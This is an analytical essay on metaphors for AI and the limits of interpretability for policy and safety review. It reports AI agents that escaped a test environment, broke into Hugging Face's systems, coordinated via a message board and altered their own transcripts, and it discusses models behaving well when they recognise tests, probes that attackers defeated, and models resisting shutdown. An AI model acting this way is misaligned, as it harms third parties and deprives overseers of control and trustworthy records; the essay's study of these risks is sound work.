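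A model can be a black box in several ways at once. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI, but they could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) points out that the words "activation" and "interpretability" never appear in METR's 91-page report, and concludes that the model seemed unreadable because nobody had tried to read it. But access might not have been enough, since, as Henry acknowledges, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had written in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act over many steps in complex environments.

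### What did the EU and the United States write?

The European Commission's 2020 white paper on AI listed "opacity ('black box-effect')" among the features that make it hard to check whether a system obeys the law. The EU's 2024 AI Act refers to the "opacity and complexity" of certain systems and requires transparency to address this. High-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and lending, must be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must supply instructions covering matters such as accuracy and known risks.

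This is mainly a remedy for secrecy. The Act does not generally require providers to choose simpler models, and a provider can't pass on an understanding it doesn't have. The difficulty is greatest where the Act gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank that uses three secret rules could easily comply, but one that uses a neural network might give a plausible explanation that does not describe how the network reached its output, as can happen with attention heat maps.

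The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 addresses the third kind of black box. It describes the inner workings of the most advanced systems as "poorly understood" and notes that experts often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. The plan argues that this makes models hard to predict, and therefore hard to use in defence and other areas where lives are at stake. It recommends a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

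The AI Act and the American plan may differ because of what each can do, rather than because "black box" has two meanings. The AI Act sets duties for companies, and lawmakers can hardly order a company to make a scientific discovery, whereas a plan for federal agencies can fund research. The American argument also works without any metaphor, because it states the problem literally. Confusion between the two meanings is more likely to mislead an official who hears "black box", thinks of secrecy, and expects that publishing a model's weights will explain its behaviour.

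### Grown, not built

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, repeats Chris Olah's saying that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built" in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, and compares training to growing a plant. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use nearly the same phrase, "Grown, Not Crafted", as a chapter title in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

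The comparison is accurate in an important respect. As Barez and colleagues put it, people specify how models learn, but not what they learn. An engineer who certifies a bridge can show the calculation behind each beam, while nobody at an AI company can do the same for each weight. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't determine how much. Amodei used the comparison to argue for more interpretability research and light disclosure rules, while Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI. They differ because of other beliefs, such as how likely they think a more capable model is to turn against people.

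In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) instead describes neural networks as "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves". Potts argues that they should therefore be easier to understand than living things, and that biologists have not given up on understanding those. People do design the architecture and training procedure, and researchers can record every activation and repeat a run, which biologists cannot do with a mouse.

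"Grown" can also make a company's decisions sound like natural events. Potts recalls that OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, and that the company fixed this by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. Design choices can even affect how easy a network is to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata returned to InceptionV1, the image classifier from early research on circuits, in which almost none of the last layer's neurons had been easy to interpret. In a version with an improved architecture but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of them were. Engineers may therefore be able to redesign a network to make it easier to understand, which a farmer can't do with a plant's cells.

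### Why would anyone want a scanner?

Amodei's essay describes a scan that could check a model for problems such as a tendency to deceive. Developers would scan the model, change its training and scan it again, as a doctor might scan a patient before and after giving a drug. Amodei expected this to be possible between 2030 and 2035, so it is too early to judge the forecast. He also set a goal for Anthropic of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

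The best argument for a scanner is that a model may behave well only because it recognises a test, and what it writes can also mislead reviewers. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents researched how to edit their own transcripts, and METR found small, successful alterations in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. Reading a model's activations does not depend on its cooperation in the same way.

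Henry describes an experiment in which examining a model's activations did expose a weakness in a test. Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 through 100 scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour. The model never misbehaved, but in more than 80 of them its output expressed suspicion of a test. The researchers then found directions in its activations that seemed to represent this suspicion, and steered the model away from them. The suspicion appeared in its output less often. With some of the directions, the model misbehaved in up to 8 or 9 per cent of cases, though the rate was between 0 and 5 per cent in most settings. Steering in random directions had neither effect.

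Anyone who had relied on the original score of zero would have been too confident. But even the worst result was no worse than the previous model's, at about 11 per cent, and Anthropic thinks that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. The experiment was also quite unlike a scan, because the researchers already knew what to look for, as it had appeared in the model's output, and they learned how much it mattered by changing the model and watching its behaviour.

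### Can anyone read a complex system?

In their AI Frontiers essay, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that the search for readable mechanisms inside a large model will probably fail. They describe a model as a complex system, with a huge number of parts joined by many weak links. Scientists rarely understand such systems by starting from the smallest parts; meteorologists, for instance, don't predict the weather by following every molecule.

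They also see a conflict in researchers wanting a description that is both detailed enough to be accurate and short enough for a person to grasp. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes. If a paragraph could explain what the model does, they argue, a far smaller model could probably do the same job. A short description has to leave things out, and it will tend to leave out the unusual cases, where many of the dangers are.

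They cite several disappointing results. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the components of a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, that took part in one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those components did worse, so others must have been involved. A 2020 study tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter most to a model, and found that they hardly changed when the researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random numbers.

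The argument about length is a weak objection to using interpretability to explain a single decision or investigate a particular failure. A mechanic can tell you why your car won't start without describing the whole engine. The argument is much stronger against using interpretability for certification, because a safety certificate amounts to a claim that nothing in the model will cause serious harm, and that claim has to account for unusual cases.

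Hendrycks and Hiscott still want to look inside models, but they prefer to do it with representation engineering, which reads and changes patterns of activity across many neurons. They argue that the MRI comparison fits this approach, since a real MRI scan can show which areas of a brain are active but can't trace a thought from neuron to neuron. That is a fair reading of the metaphor, but the coarser approach has its own problems. Barez and colleagues report that steering vectors taken from one set of examples often work less well on related tasks, and that there is no warning when they stop working.

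Since that essay appeared, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire have reported much more optimistic results. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles", and estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, 7 per cent have two related ones, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The new figures come from preliminary audits and depend on what counts as one job, and Cammarata calls the conclusion a working hypothesis.

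Even if it is right, knowing what each part does may not make the whole easy to follow. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that one model could predict text almost as well using only a small share of its neurons at a time as it could using all of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated this kind of test on 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent to 21.5 per cent as the models got larger, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Research may therefore turn the third kind of black box into the second, in which every step makes sense but there are too many for a person to follow.

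### Anatomy and error rates

Radiologists know what a healthy liver looks like and where to find it, and they have studies of how often a scan misses a tumour or shows one that isn't there. Interpretability researchers have only partial equivalents of that knowledge and those studies.

Researchers still disagree about which parts of a neural network an "MRI for AI" should show. Goodfire studies neurons, while others use directions, dictionary features or components of the weights. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when this neuron activates does not mention John, so a researcher who looked only at its inputs would miss what it does.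 In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less, which suggests that a map based on neurons might work.

Careful explanations of small networks have also needed revision. Barez and colleagues give the example of networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. In 2023, researchers published an explanation of how these networks perform the operations. In 2024, others called it incomplete and proposed a different one, and in 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete.

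Error rates matter even more for policy, because a clear scan can't be interpreted without them. Suppose that 10 out of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a scan wrongly flags 5 per cent of the safe ones. If the scan catches nine of the ten dangerous models, a clear result lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. If it catches only three, the chance is still about 0.7 per cent. The second case resembles an example from Barez and colleagues, in which a team reports finding "no deception circuit" after examining 30 per cent of a model's computations.

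Researchers can measure detection rates on models deliberately trained to misbehave. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in such models. As detectors of harmful text, neurons generally beat keyword searches but were usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Barez and colleagues, however, cite an experiment in which current tools for reading activations gave AI auditing agents no clear advantage over testing behaviour alone.

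Detection rates measured on planted faults may not hold for faults that arise naturally. They may also fall if a model adapts to avoid detection, which tumours don't do in response to MRI scans. Henry cites work by Bailey and colleagues in which a probe's detection rate dropped to zero, although the attackers needed access to the probe or control over the model's training.

### What did safety reviewers rely on in 2026?

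The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report*, completed in August 2026, makes eight main claims about the company's models, including that they are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed. None of the eight is specifically about interpretability. Interpretability could contribute through the alignment assessment that supports the claim about unnoticed misalignment, since Anthropic's earlier assessment of Sonnet 4.5 included the steering experiment.

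METR published its assessment of this section in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers relied solely on the report, so they did not inspect any activations, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

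METR (2026) had earlier reviewed Claude Opus 4.6, and the public evidence it gathered itself was behavioural, such as the length of the tasks the model could complete. As models improve, the claim that a model has no strong hidden capabilities will be harder to defend, and reviewers will need a different and better kind of evidence.

Barez and colleagues doubt that internal inspection alone can provide this evidence. They conclude that interpretability is "not a panacea" and should be one of several layers of defence. They also call the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested". Potts, who is generally optimistic about the field, would rely on large-scale adversarial testing of behaviour for now and treat interpretability as a long-term investment.

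Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its priorities, as Google DeepMind's did in 2025. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team used to aim mainly at fully understanding a model's mechanisms, and now gives more weight to work that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a human or automated reader to check. This increases the need for a scanner but doesn't show that one will work. The team also uses interpretability to investigate incidents of model misbehavior, which requires explaining a known event rather than searching the whole model for unknown dangers.

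An official can usually put more trust in an inspection that finds a problem than in one that finds nothing, because the problem can be checked. Shone and Dunlap examined models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous knowledge about hacking, and found that most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Other researchers can check this by trying to recover the knowledge. A finding of no problem is much harder to check, so Barez and colleagues want researchers to state exactly what they examined. For example, a developer might report finding no deception circuit among the 10 per cent of connections with the highest scores, and a regulator could then ask about the other 90 per cent.

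## Is a language model a parrot, a tool or a mind, and what rules follow?

Few officials will look at a model's activations, but a minister deciding whether staff may draft policy with a chatbot still needs a picture of the model as a whole. People commonly compare it to a parrot, a calculator, a library or a mind. Some of these comparisons answer different questions. *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* lists "stochastic parrot" among terms for how AI works and "tool" among terms for how people relate to it, so someone can consistently accept both.

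### What was the parrot meant to show?

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) describes a language model as a system that "haphazardly" stitches together sequences of words based on how probable they are, without reference to meaning. "Stochastic" means random according to a probability distribution.

In their account, a language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings, and a speaker uses the forms to convey something to a listener. The models they discussed were trained only on forms. They argued that a model's text can seem coherent because readers habitually look for a speaker's intention behind any words they understand.

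This explains some conversations that seem to reveal feelings. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine came to believe that a chatbot called LaMDA was sentient. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026), LaMDA had told him that being switched off "would be exactly like death for me". People have written a great deal about fearing death, so a program that produces likely continuations of text could give this answer whether or not it feared anything.

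Bender, Gebru and colleagues also concluded that developers should collect only as much training data as they could document. They thought researchers were wasting effort on tests of language understanding that models could pass by exploiting accidental cues. They worried that readers would trust generated text as if someone were accountable for it.

In an October 2024 interview, published as *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), Bender said that the verb "to parrot" is a better source for the metaphor than the bird, because real parrots undoubtedly have inner lives. The argument about generated text had felt like "thin ice" in 2020, when most language models were parts of larger systems, doing jobs such as choosing between possible transcriptions of a recording. The phrase "stochastic parrot" caught on anyway, and the American Dialect Society made it the AI-related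 word of the year for 2023. It also became an insult. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u", which Bender thinks belittles people to make bigger claims for the models.

Making Science Public (2025) still included a related metaphor, "autocompletion on steroids", in a list of current metaphors. It describes the last step accurately, but developers also train models on people's preferences, so the next-token probabilities no longer simply estimate how a typical text would continue. The metaphor also suggests that a model never prepares for anything beyond the next word, but Claude sometimes planned a rhyme before it began the line.

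### Proofs that nobody had written

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI announced the result in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) and published a version of the proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The models can't have copied the proof from their training data, because nobody had found one before.

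Novel output alone doesn't refute the parrot metaphor. Bender said in the interview that models parrot their training data "but not verbatim", which is what "stochastic" was meant to convey. The claim that a model's output is true or useful only "by chance" is harder to defend. A proof fails if any step fails, so a model that got each step right 99 per cent of the time, independently, would get a 1,000-step proof entirely right about once in 23,000 attempts. A proof checker could pick out the successful attempt. At 90 per cent per step, no feasible number of attempts would be enough. The model therefore has to be very reliable, or good at correcting itself, for the checker to be useful.

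Computer checking is also evidence against the argument that readers supply the coherence in a language model's text. A person may find sense in a text that has none, but the proof checker Lean only applies fixed rules to each step.

The claim about meaning holds up better under this test. A formal proof is a string of symbols that follows rules, so someone who agrees with Bender can reply that the proof shows how much a program can do with forms alone. The Othello experiment is harder to reconcile with the claim. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) says that a model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world", but a small transformer trained only on records of moves represented which discs belonged to which player. This shows that training on forms can produce a representation of the situation those forms describe, although a board of 64 squares is far simpler than the world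 and the experiment doesn't show that the network meant anything by its moves.

Neither result affects the claim about accountability. Bender, Gebru and colleagues proposed asking whether a system, or the organisation deploying it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. However good a model becomes at mathematics, people harmed by its errors still need a person or company to hold responsible. In an interview with Gulan (2026), Bender called for rules on privacy, the environment and workers' right to organise, and for protection from synthetic media, including ways to verify that a picture or text is authentic. Verification matters more as models improve, because fakes get harder to spot. Officials make a mistake only if they infer from "parrot" that a model can't do anything new, and so ignore the risk that it will find a new way into a computer system.

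### A calculator that can be wrong

Guidance for policymakers has explicitly adopted the tool metaphor. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) calls it a "category error" to understand a language model in human terms, and recommends thinking of the model as a calculator that returns a plausible continuation of a text instead of an exact answer. Its five principles are control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. It also tells policymakers that models represent concepts "as directions in a geometric space", which presents the linear representation hypothesis as fact.

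From the calculator comparison, they conclude that using a model without saying so is not plagiarism, because plagiarism means taking another person's work and there is no such person behind a model's output. They still want officials to disclose it, because a policy's legitimacy depends on people being able to understand how it was drafted. Someone who used a model to correct grammar needs to disclose less than someone who used it for the substance. They follow this rule themselves, disclosing that a model helped to collect and synthesise their sources, criticise and edit the document, and write the first draft of a table.

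The comparison rightly keeps responsibility with people. Under the CRAFT principles, a named person must answer for every decision to which a model contributes, and institutions must remain able to do the work without it. But a calculator would be a poor guide to several of the other rules. Suppose an official knew only that a model resembled one of three familiar things:

| Possible rule | Calculator | Human assistant | Library |
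|---|---|---|---|
| Check the output | Little reason to | Yes | Yes |
| Make a named person answer for the work | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disclose how it was used | Little reason to | Sometimes | Yes, by citing sources |
| Treat uncredited use as plagiarism | No | Possibly | Yes, if someone else wrote the passage |

Fourie and colleagues' rules that users should verify a model's output and disclose its use are sound, but the comparison with a calculator does little to support them. People seldom check a calculator's answers, and nobody discloses having used one. Fourie and colleagues base the first rule on how a model differs from a calculator, which they state clearly, and the second on an argument about legitimacy.

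Their view of plagiarism does rely on the comparison, and comparing a model to a library instead suggests a different answer. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce almost all of the first *Harry Potter* book. If a model gives an official a memorised passage and the official publishes it as their own, the official fails to credit a human author. Under a better rule, officials would search for the source of any distinctive passage before using it.

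A calculator also does nothing between keystrokes, unlike the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Suleyman (2026) recounts in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* that roughly 1,200 agents, with the simple objective of maximising their score on a benchmark, built a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on it to coordinate the attack. Freire and colleagues suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that acts with some autonomy towards goals that people have set. This term keeps the responsibility with people but adds a duty that the comparison with a calculator doesn't imply. Such a system can do harm before it gives a final answer, so somebody has to limit what it can reach and watch what it does, as well as check the answer.

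### A library or a bureaucracy

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that large models belong in the same category as writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have accumulated. A price, for example, condenses many facts about supply and demand into one number, and a buyer can act on it without knowing any of them. A model similarly condenses a large body of text and lets people rework it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is in effect drawing on letters by thousands of earlier applicants.

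This view explains where a model's abilities come from and predicts where errors should be common. Farrell and colleagues expect models to be most accurate in situations that are frequent in their training data and least accurate in rare or new ones. *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by two of the same researchers, adds that a model may give no sign that a situation is unfamiliar. For example, an official who gets a sensible parking policy for a large city from a model may get a bad policy on fishing rights for a small island community, written just as confidently.

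Comparing language models to print and markets also makes it seem natural to govern the models through institutions. Societies responded to print with editors, peer review and libel law, and to markets with deposit insurance and securities regulators. Farrell and colleagues therefore ask who profits from a model, whose views it leaves out, and which institutions could correct it. For example, they expect conflict between the people who produce information and the companies that distribute it, since the two sides need each other but disagree over how much the companies should pay.

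In March 2025, Farrell and colleagues also wrote that large models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents and that "scaling", meaning more data and computing power, would not change this. They allowed that artificial agents might exist one day, but thought all current attempts were very far from human abilities. Evidence from 2026 is hard to reconcile with that assessment. The proof of a conjecture open since 1991 surely drew on methods in the mathematical literature, but it also required combining them into a new theorem, which a library can't do.

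The comparison with a bureaucracy fits better, because bureaucracies act without having a mind of their own. They issue orders, spend money and sometimes pursue a target in ways that defeat its purpose. An agency that manipulates its statistics to meet a target is somewhat like AI agents that attack another company's computers to improve a test score. But societies control bureaucracies partly through the people who work in them, who can refuse an order, talk to a journalist or go to prison. A group of AI agents has no such people, so some of the usual safeguards would be missing.

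The Knight essay also argues that the rival picture, of AI as a superhuman agent, has already affected policy. It calls claims about human-level AI "seemingly one influence" on the Trump administration's cuts to federal agencies. The hedge is appropriate, since governments cut agencies for many reasons. Better evidence would be a document in which an official justified dismissing staff by saying that AI would replace them.

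### Why does fluent text suggest a mind?

The best practical case for describing a model as a mind is that it helps people predict what the model will do. Freire and colleagues discuss the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals. An investigator who assumed that the agents in the Hugging Face incident wanted a high score would have predicted their behaviour far better than one who tried to trace the models' arithmetic. The experiments on a global workspace offer some evidence from inside the model that it resembles a mind, at least in function.

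Descartes believed that the only reliable outward sign of thought was the ability to arrange words appropriately in endlessly varied circumstances, and that no machine could do this. Language models now do it well enough that anyone who accepts his test has to credit them with thought or find a better test.

Many people would rather find a better test for minds, because humans see them so readily. In a classic experiment, viewers described an animation of triangles and circles as a scene of pursuit, conflict and escape. Users of ELIZA, an early and very simple chatbot, attributed understanding and empathy to it. TechSpot reports that in a 2024 survey of 300 people in the United States, 67 per cent attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, and frequent users were more likely to do so.

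In *What if we chose new metaphors for artificial intelligence?*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Boucher (2021) warns that human terms such as "intelligence" and "learning" create three risks. People may give AI systems tasks beyond their competence. When something goes wrong, they may blame the machine instead of the organisation that relied on it. And they may see people and machines as competitors when the two could do complementary work.

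These risks are plausible, but the evidence that describing AI in human terms causes people to trust it too much is weak. Boucher cites no experiment that tests this. The survey of ChatGPT users can't show whether using a chatbot makes people see a mind in it or whether people who see a mind use it more. The American study of metaphors for AI found that people who used human-like and warm descriptions tended to trust AI more, but it has a similar problem. Neither study measured the system's reliability, so neither can show that people trusted it too much. A better test would be to describe the same assistant as a colleague to some people and as a program to others, include some wrong answers, and count how many of them each group accepted.

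Even if human descriptions do cause excessive trust, models could still have minds, though the impression of a mind would be poor evidence of one. The word "mind" also covers two things that psychologists separate, agency (such as planning and self-control) and experience (such as pain and pleasure). The Hugging Face incident is evidence of agency, which is a reason for containment and monitoring. It isn't evidence for or against experience, which would be the reason to protect a model's welfare.

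### What do the laws call it?

Boucher also examined how the EU defined AI. In 2018 the European Commission described it as systems that "display intelligent behaviour", which Boucher considered too ambiguous for a law. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act instead listed techniques, including machine learning, expert systems and statistics. Boucher saw the variety of this list as a sign of the metaphor's power, since the techniques share little besides the name "AI".

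The final Act of 2024 dropped the list and defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. The US National AI Initiative Act of 2020 refers to "human-defined objectives", which suits a tool, but also to systems that "perceive" their environments, which sounds more like a mind. Neither definition requires deciding whether AI is a tool or a mind.

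Reed (2025), in *Human like or a tool?*, plans to compare the metaphors in these two acts and ask how they shape ideas of accountability and liability, but has published no findings so far. Any such study will face a problem that Stone (2026) describes in *Narrative Frames*. Researchers who analyse metaphors in politics often invent categories for each study, which makes their results hard to compare. Stone proposes a standard list of 49 categories. Even with better categories, the American act mainly organises federal research, so its rules would probably differ from the EU's whatever metaphors it used. The same basic difficulty arises with the US AI Action Plan.

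Boucher also criticised the "AI race" metaphor. A race has one finishing line and one winner, so the metaphor can lead a government to follow whoever seems to be ahead. Boucher suggested speaking instead of an "AI Olympics", with many kinds of success and many events, some of which the EU could still want to win.

### Is there anything to protect?

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, shows how the choice of metaphor can determine whether a question arises at all. In January, Anthropic published a "constitution" for Claude, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants and which it also uses in training. Anthropic wants neither to overstate the likelihood that Claude is a moral patient (a being whose interests matter morally) nor to "dismiss it out of hand" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). According to Lawfare, the document presents Claude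 as having agency rather than as a passive tool, since Claude may refuse even Anthropic's instructions if it judges them sufficiently unethical.

Anthropic has acted on this uncertainty. In February it held a "retirement interview" with an older model, Claude Opus 3, and gave it a blog because the model had asked to keep sharing its reflections. In October it banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, a rule that applies only in extreme cases.

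Suleyman calls AI systems "sequence completion engines, internally hollow". If that is right, a model has no more welfare than a calculator. But calling them "hollow" asserts this without giving a reason, so his case depends on his other arguments.

One criticism is that Anthropic's reasoning is circular. The company trains Claude on a document that describes Claude's moral status as uncertain, so Claude's own expressions of uncertainty about it are a predictable result of training and not evidence of anything. This is a good argument against relying on what Claude says about itself. It applies equally to a model trained to deny being conscious, which would deny it whether or not it was conscious. Evidence for either view has to come from other sources, such as experiments on a model's activations.

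Suleyman also argues that consciousness probably depends on biology, because it likely evolved to help living things survive and a language model has no drive to stay alive. This may well be correct, but Suleyman accepts that the science is unsettled. The argument therefore supports giving model welfare a low priority, but not the flat statement that AIs are not conscious. In a November post quoted in Sina's *微软AI负责人警告：别让AI拥有自己的意识* (2026), Suleyman demanded that anyone with evidence of AI consciousness disclose it publicly and immediately. That is a sensible rule, but it would be pointless if no such evidence could exist.

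Suleyman's most important argument is that a model that believes it may have rights could resist people who try to restrict it or shut it down. TechSpot reports that he considers it "very dangerous" to tell a model in training that its developers will protect its welfare. He points to the Hugging Face incident and asks readers to imagine agents that also believed they were unfairly imprisoned. But the agents in that incident were OpenAI's, and they misbehaved in pursuit of a benchmark score. The incident shows that agents can be hard to control without believing they have rights, but not whether such a belief would make things worse.

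Researchers could test this without settling whether models are conscious. They could train two copies of a model identically, except that only one copy's training documents would include passages about its moral status, then compare how often each copy resists shutdown or evades monitoring. If the copy trained on those passages did so more often, Anthropic would have a strong reason to remove them. It could still keep its ban on cruelty, because a rule for users doesn't have to be part of a model's training.

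## What do critics propose instead, and does changing the words help?

Critics of these metaphors have proposed four main remedies: avoiding words that normally describe humans, giving people a short explanation of how the systems work, testing claims more strictly, and using several comparisons together.

### Taking out the human words

In a February 2026 paper, Inie, Zukerman and Bender sorted the human terms that people apply to AI into eight categories, including thinking, feeling, communicating and filling a human role such as tutor. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on "De-anthropomorphizing 'AI'"*, lists some of the replacements they suggest:

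| Usual wording | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Probabilistic automation |
| Image recognition | Image labeling |
| The model shows bias | The model reflects bias |
| ChatGPT assisted students | The students used ChatGPT |

The last replacement changes the claim, because it names the people who acted. "Probabilistic automation" mainly changes the tone, and "reflects" replaces a human metaphor with a mirror metaphor. *On the Speculative Terminology Surrounding AI* recommends "crunching numbers" for what a model does, and notes that this is a metaphor too. "Training" and "weights" also began as metaphors, so a critic has to explain why one metaphor misleads more than another.

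Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, argue that describing AI in human terms encourages misplaced trust and hides the people responsible for a system. They would ask what a model is "good for" instead of what it is "good at", which leads to asking who is using it and why. Those questions are useful to a school buying software, but less so to a safety tester, who has to look for abilities that serve nobody's purpose. Nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to break into Hugging Face's systems, so "OpenAI used AI to break into Hugging Face" would be misleading. "OpenAI ran programs that broke into Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to" is accurate and names the company, but it still describes the break-in as something the programs did.

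Literal descriptions can also be too long to reason with. The literal version of "Claude planned the rhyme" is that activations which make "rabbit" more likely were present before the line began, and that suppressing them changed how the line ended. A researcher needs that full description once, but will want a shorter label when comparing ten such findings. Bender and Inie concede that technical descriptions mean little to most users, and they call for better metaphors as well as plainer words.

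### Do readers respond to the wording?

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, edited articles about language models and recommendation systems into two versions, only one of which described the systems in human terms. That version says nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other says nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The analysis included 718 people in the United States, who each answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages.

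The researchers compared the two versions on 13 measures using Bayes factors, which show how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. When they combined the data for both technologies, the evidence favoured no difference on 12 measures and was inconclusive on whether AI will be as good as human teachers. Human wording made no detectable difference to how people divided responsibility between the developer, the user and the AI, although critics fear that it shifts blame from companies to machines.

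Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, and their view of its effect on society became clearly more negative, so a single reading can change opinions. This group also lost confidence in safety testing, but the questions about it differed before and after the reading, which may explain some of the change.

Hou and colleagues caution that small effects could build up over years of exposure. Their participants had presumably seen the human terms many times before, and reading eight pages without them may not undo that. An earlier experiment by Inie, Druga and colleagues, *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), made an even smaller change. It used pairs of short product descriptions that differed in four or five human terms of one kind. A product that was "identifying ways to save money" in one version was "providing suggestions" in the other, which still describes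 the product as acting. According to Hou and colleagues, the wording in this earlier experiment had no overall effect on trust.

More accurate wording could still make papers clearer, even if it changes nobody's opinion of AI. In *AnthroScore*, Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024) prefer "the model's performance is poor" to "the model struggles", and suggest that authors disclose what they did to avoid describing models in human terms.

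### Who benefits from a double meaning?

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni use the term "strategic polysemy" for useful double meanings like that of "hallucination", and they coined "glosslighting" for the practice of relying on them. Another of their examples is "reasoning". In a well-known paper, Wei and colleagues described a method in which a model writes intermediate steps before its answer. They left open whether the network was actually reasoning, but used the phrase "elicits reasoning" in the title.

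LaCroix and colleagues call even unintended ambiguity strategic, because its effects are foreseeable and because funders, journalists and investors reward exciting words. Their charge therefore holds only if the everyday meaning has effects. They quote headlines, including one about an executive's claim that models hallucinate less than people. Headlines show that a word has spread, but not that anybody invested or legislated differently because of it.

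Hou and colleagues' results are a reason for doubt, although investors and grant reviewers may respond differently from the public. Researchers could test this by sending reviewers the same grant proposal, with "reasoning" in half the copies and "intermediate text" in the rest, and comparing the scores.

LaCroix and colleagues are more convincing about how hard it is to challenge an established term. People can say that language models hallucinate without explaining the word, but anyone who denies it has to explain first what is wrong with the word, or they will seem to be claiming that models make no errors.

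The evidence from law is also mixed. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* collects human terms for AI from policy debates and some legislation, and argues that they can shape definitions and duties. To show this for a particular law, we would need evidence that a different word would have led to a different duty. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Lin (2026) discusses in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, a tribunal held the airline liable for false information from its chatbot. It rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible, so thinking of the chatbot as an agent did not protect the company.

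### Where did the chatbot keep that?

Lin proposes replacing slogans with a minimal model of how these systems work, based on four distinctions. Lin distinguishes how developers trained a model from the product they built around it, the range of texts a model could produce from the one it did produce, three kinds of memory from one another, and being able to do a task from being an agent.

Lin applies the third distinction to two opposite misconceptions, that a chatbot remembers everything users tell it and that it remembers nothing. Suppose you tell a chatbot on Monday that you are allergic to nuts. On Friday, in a new conversation, you ask for a cake recipe, and it suggests one that is "safe for your nut allergy".

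| Where the information could be | Is it there on Friday? |
|---|---|
| The model's weights | No, because ordinary use does not change them |
| The context, meaning the text the model receives with your question | Only if the product adds it |
| A store outside the model, such as a user profile or log | Yes, if the product saved it |

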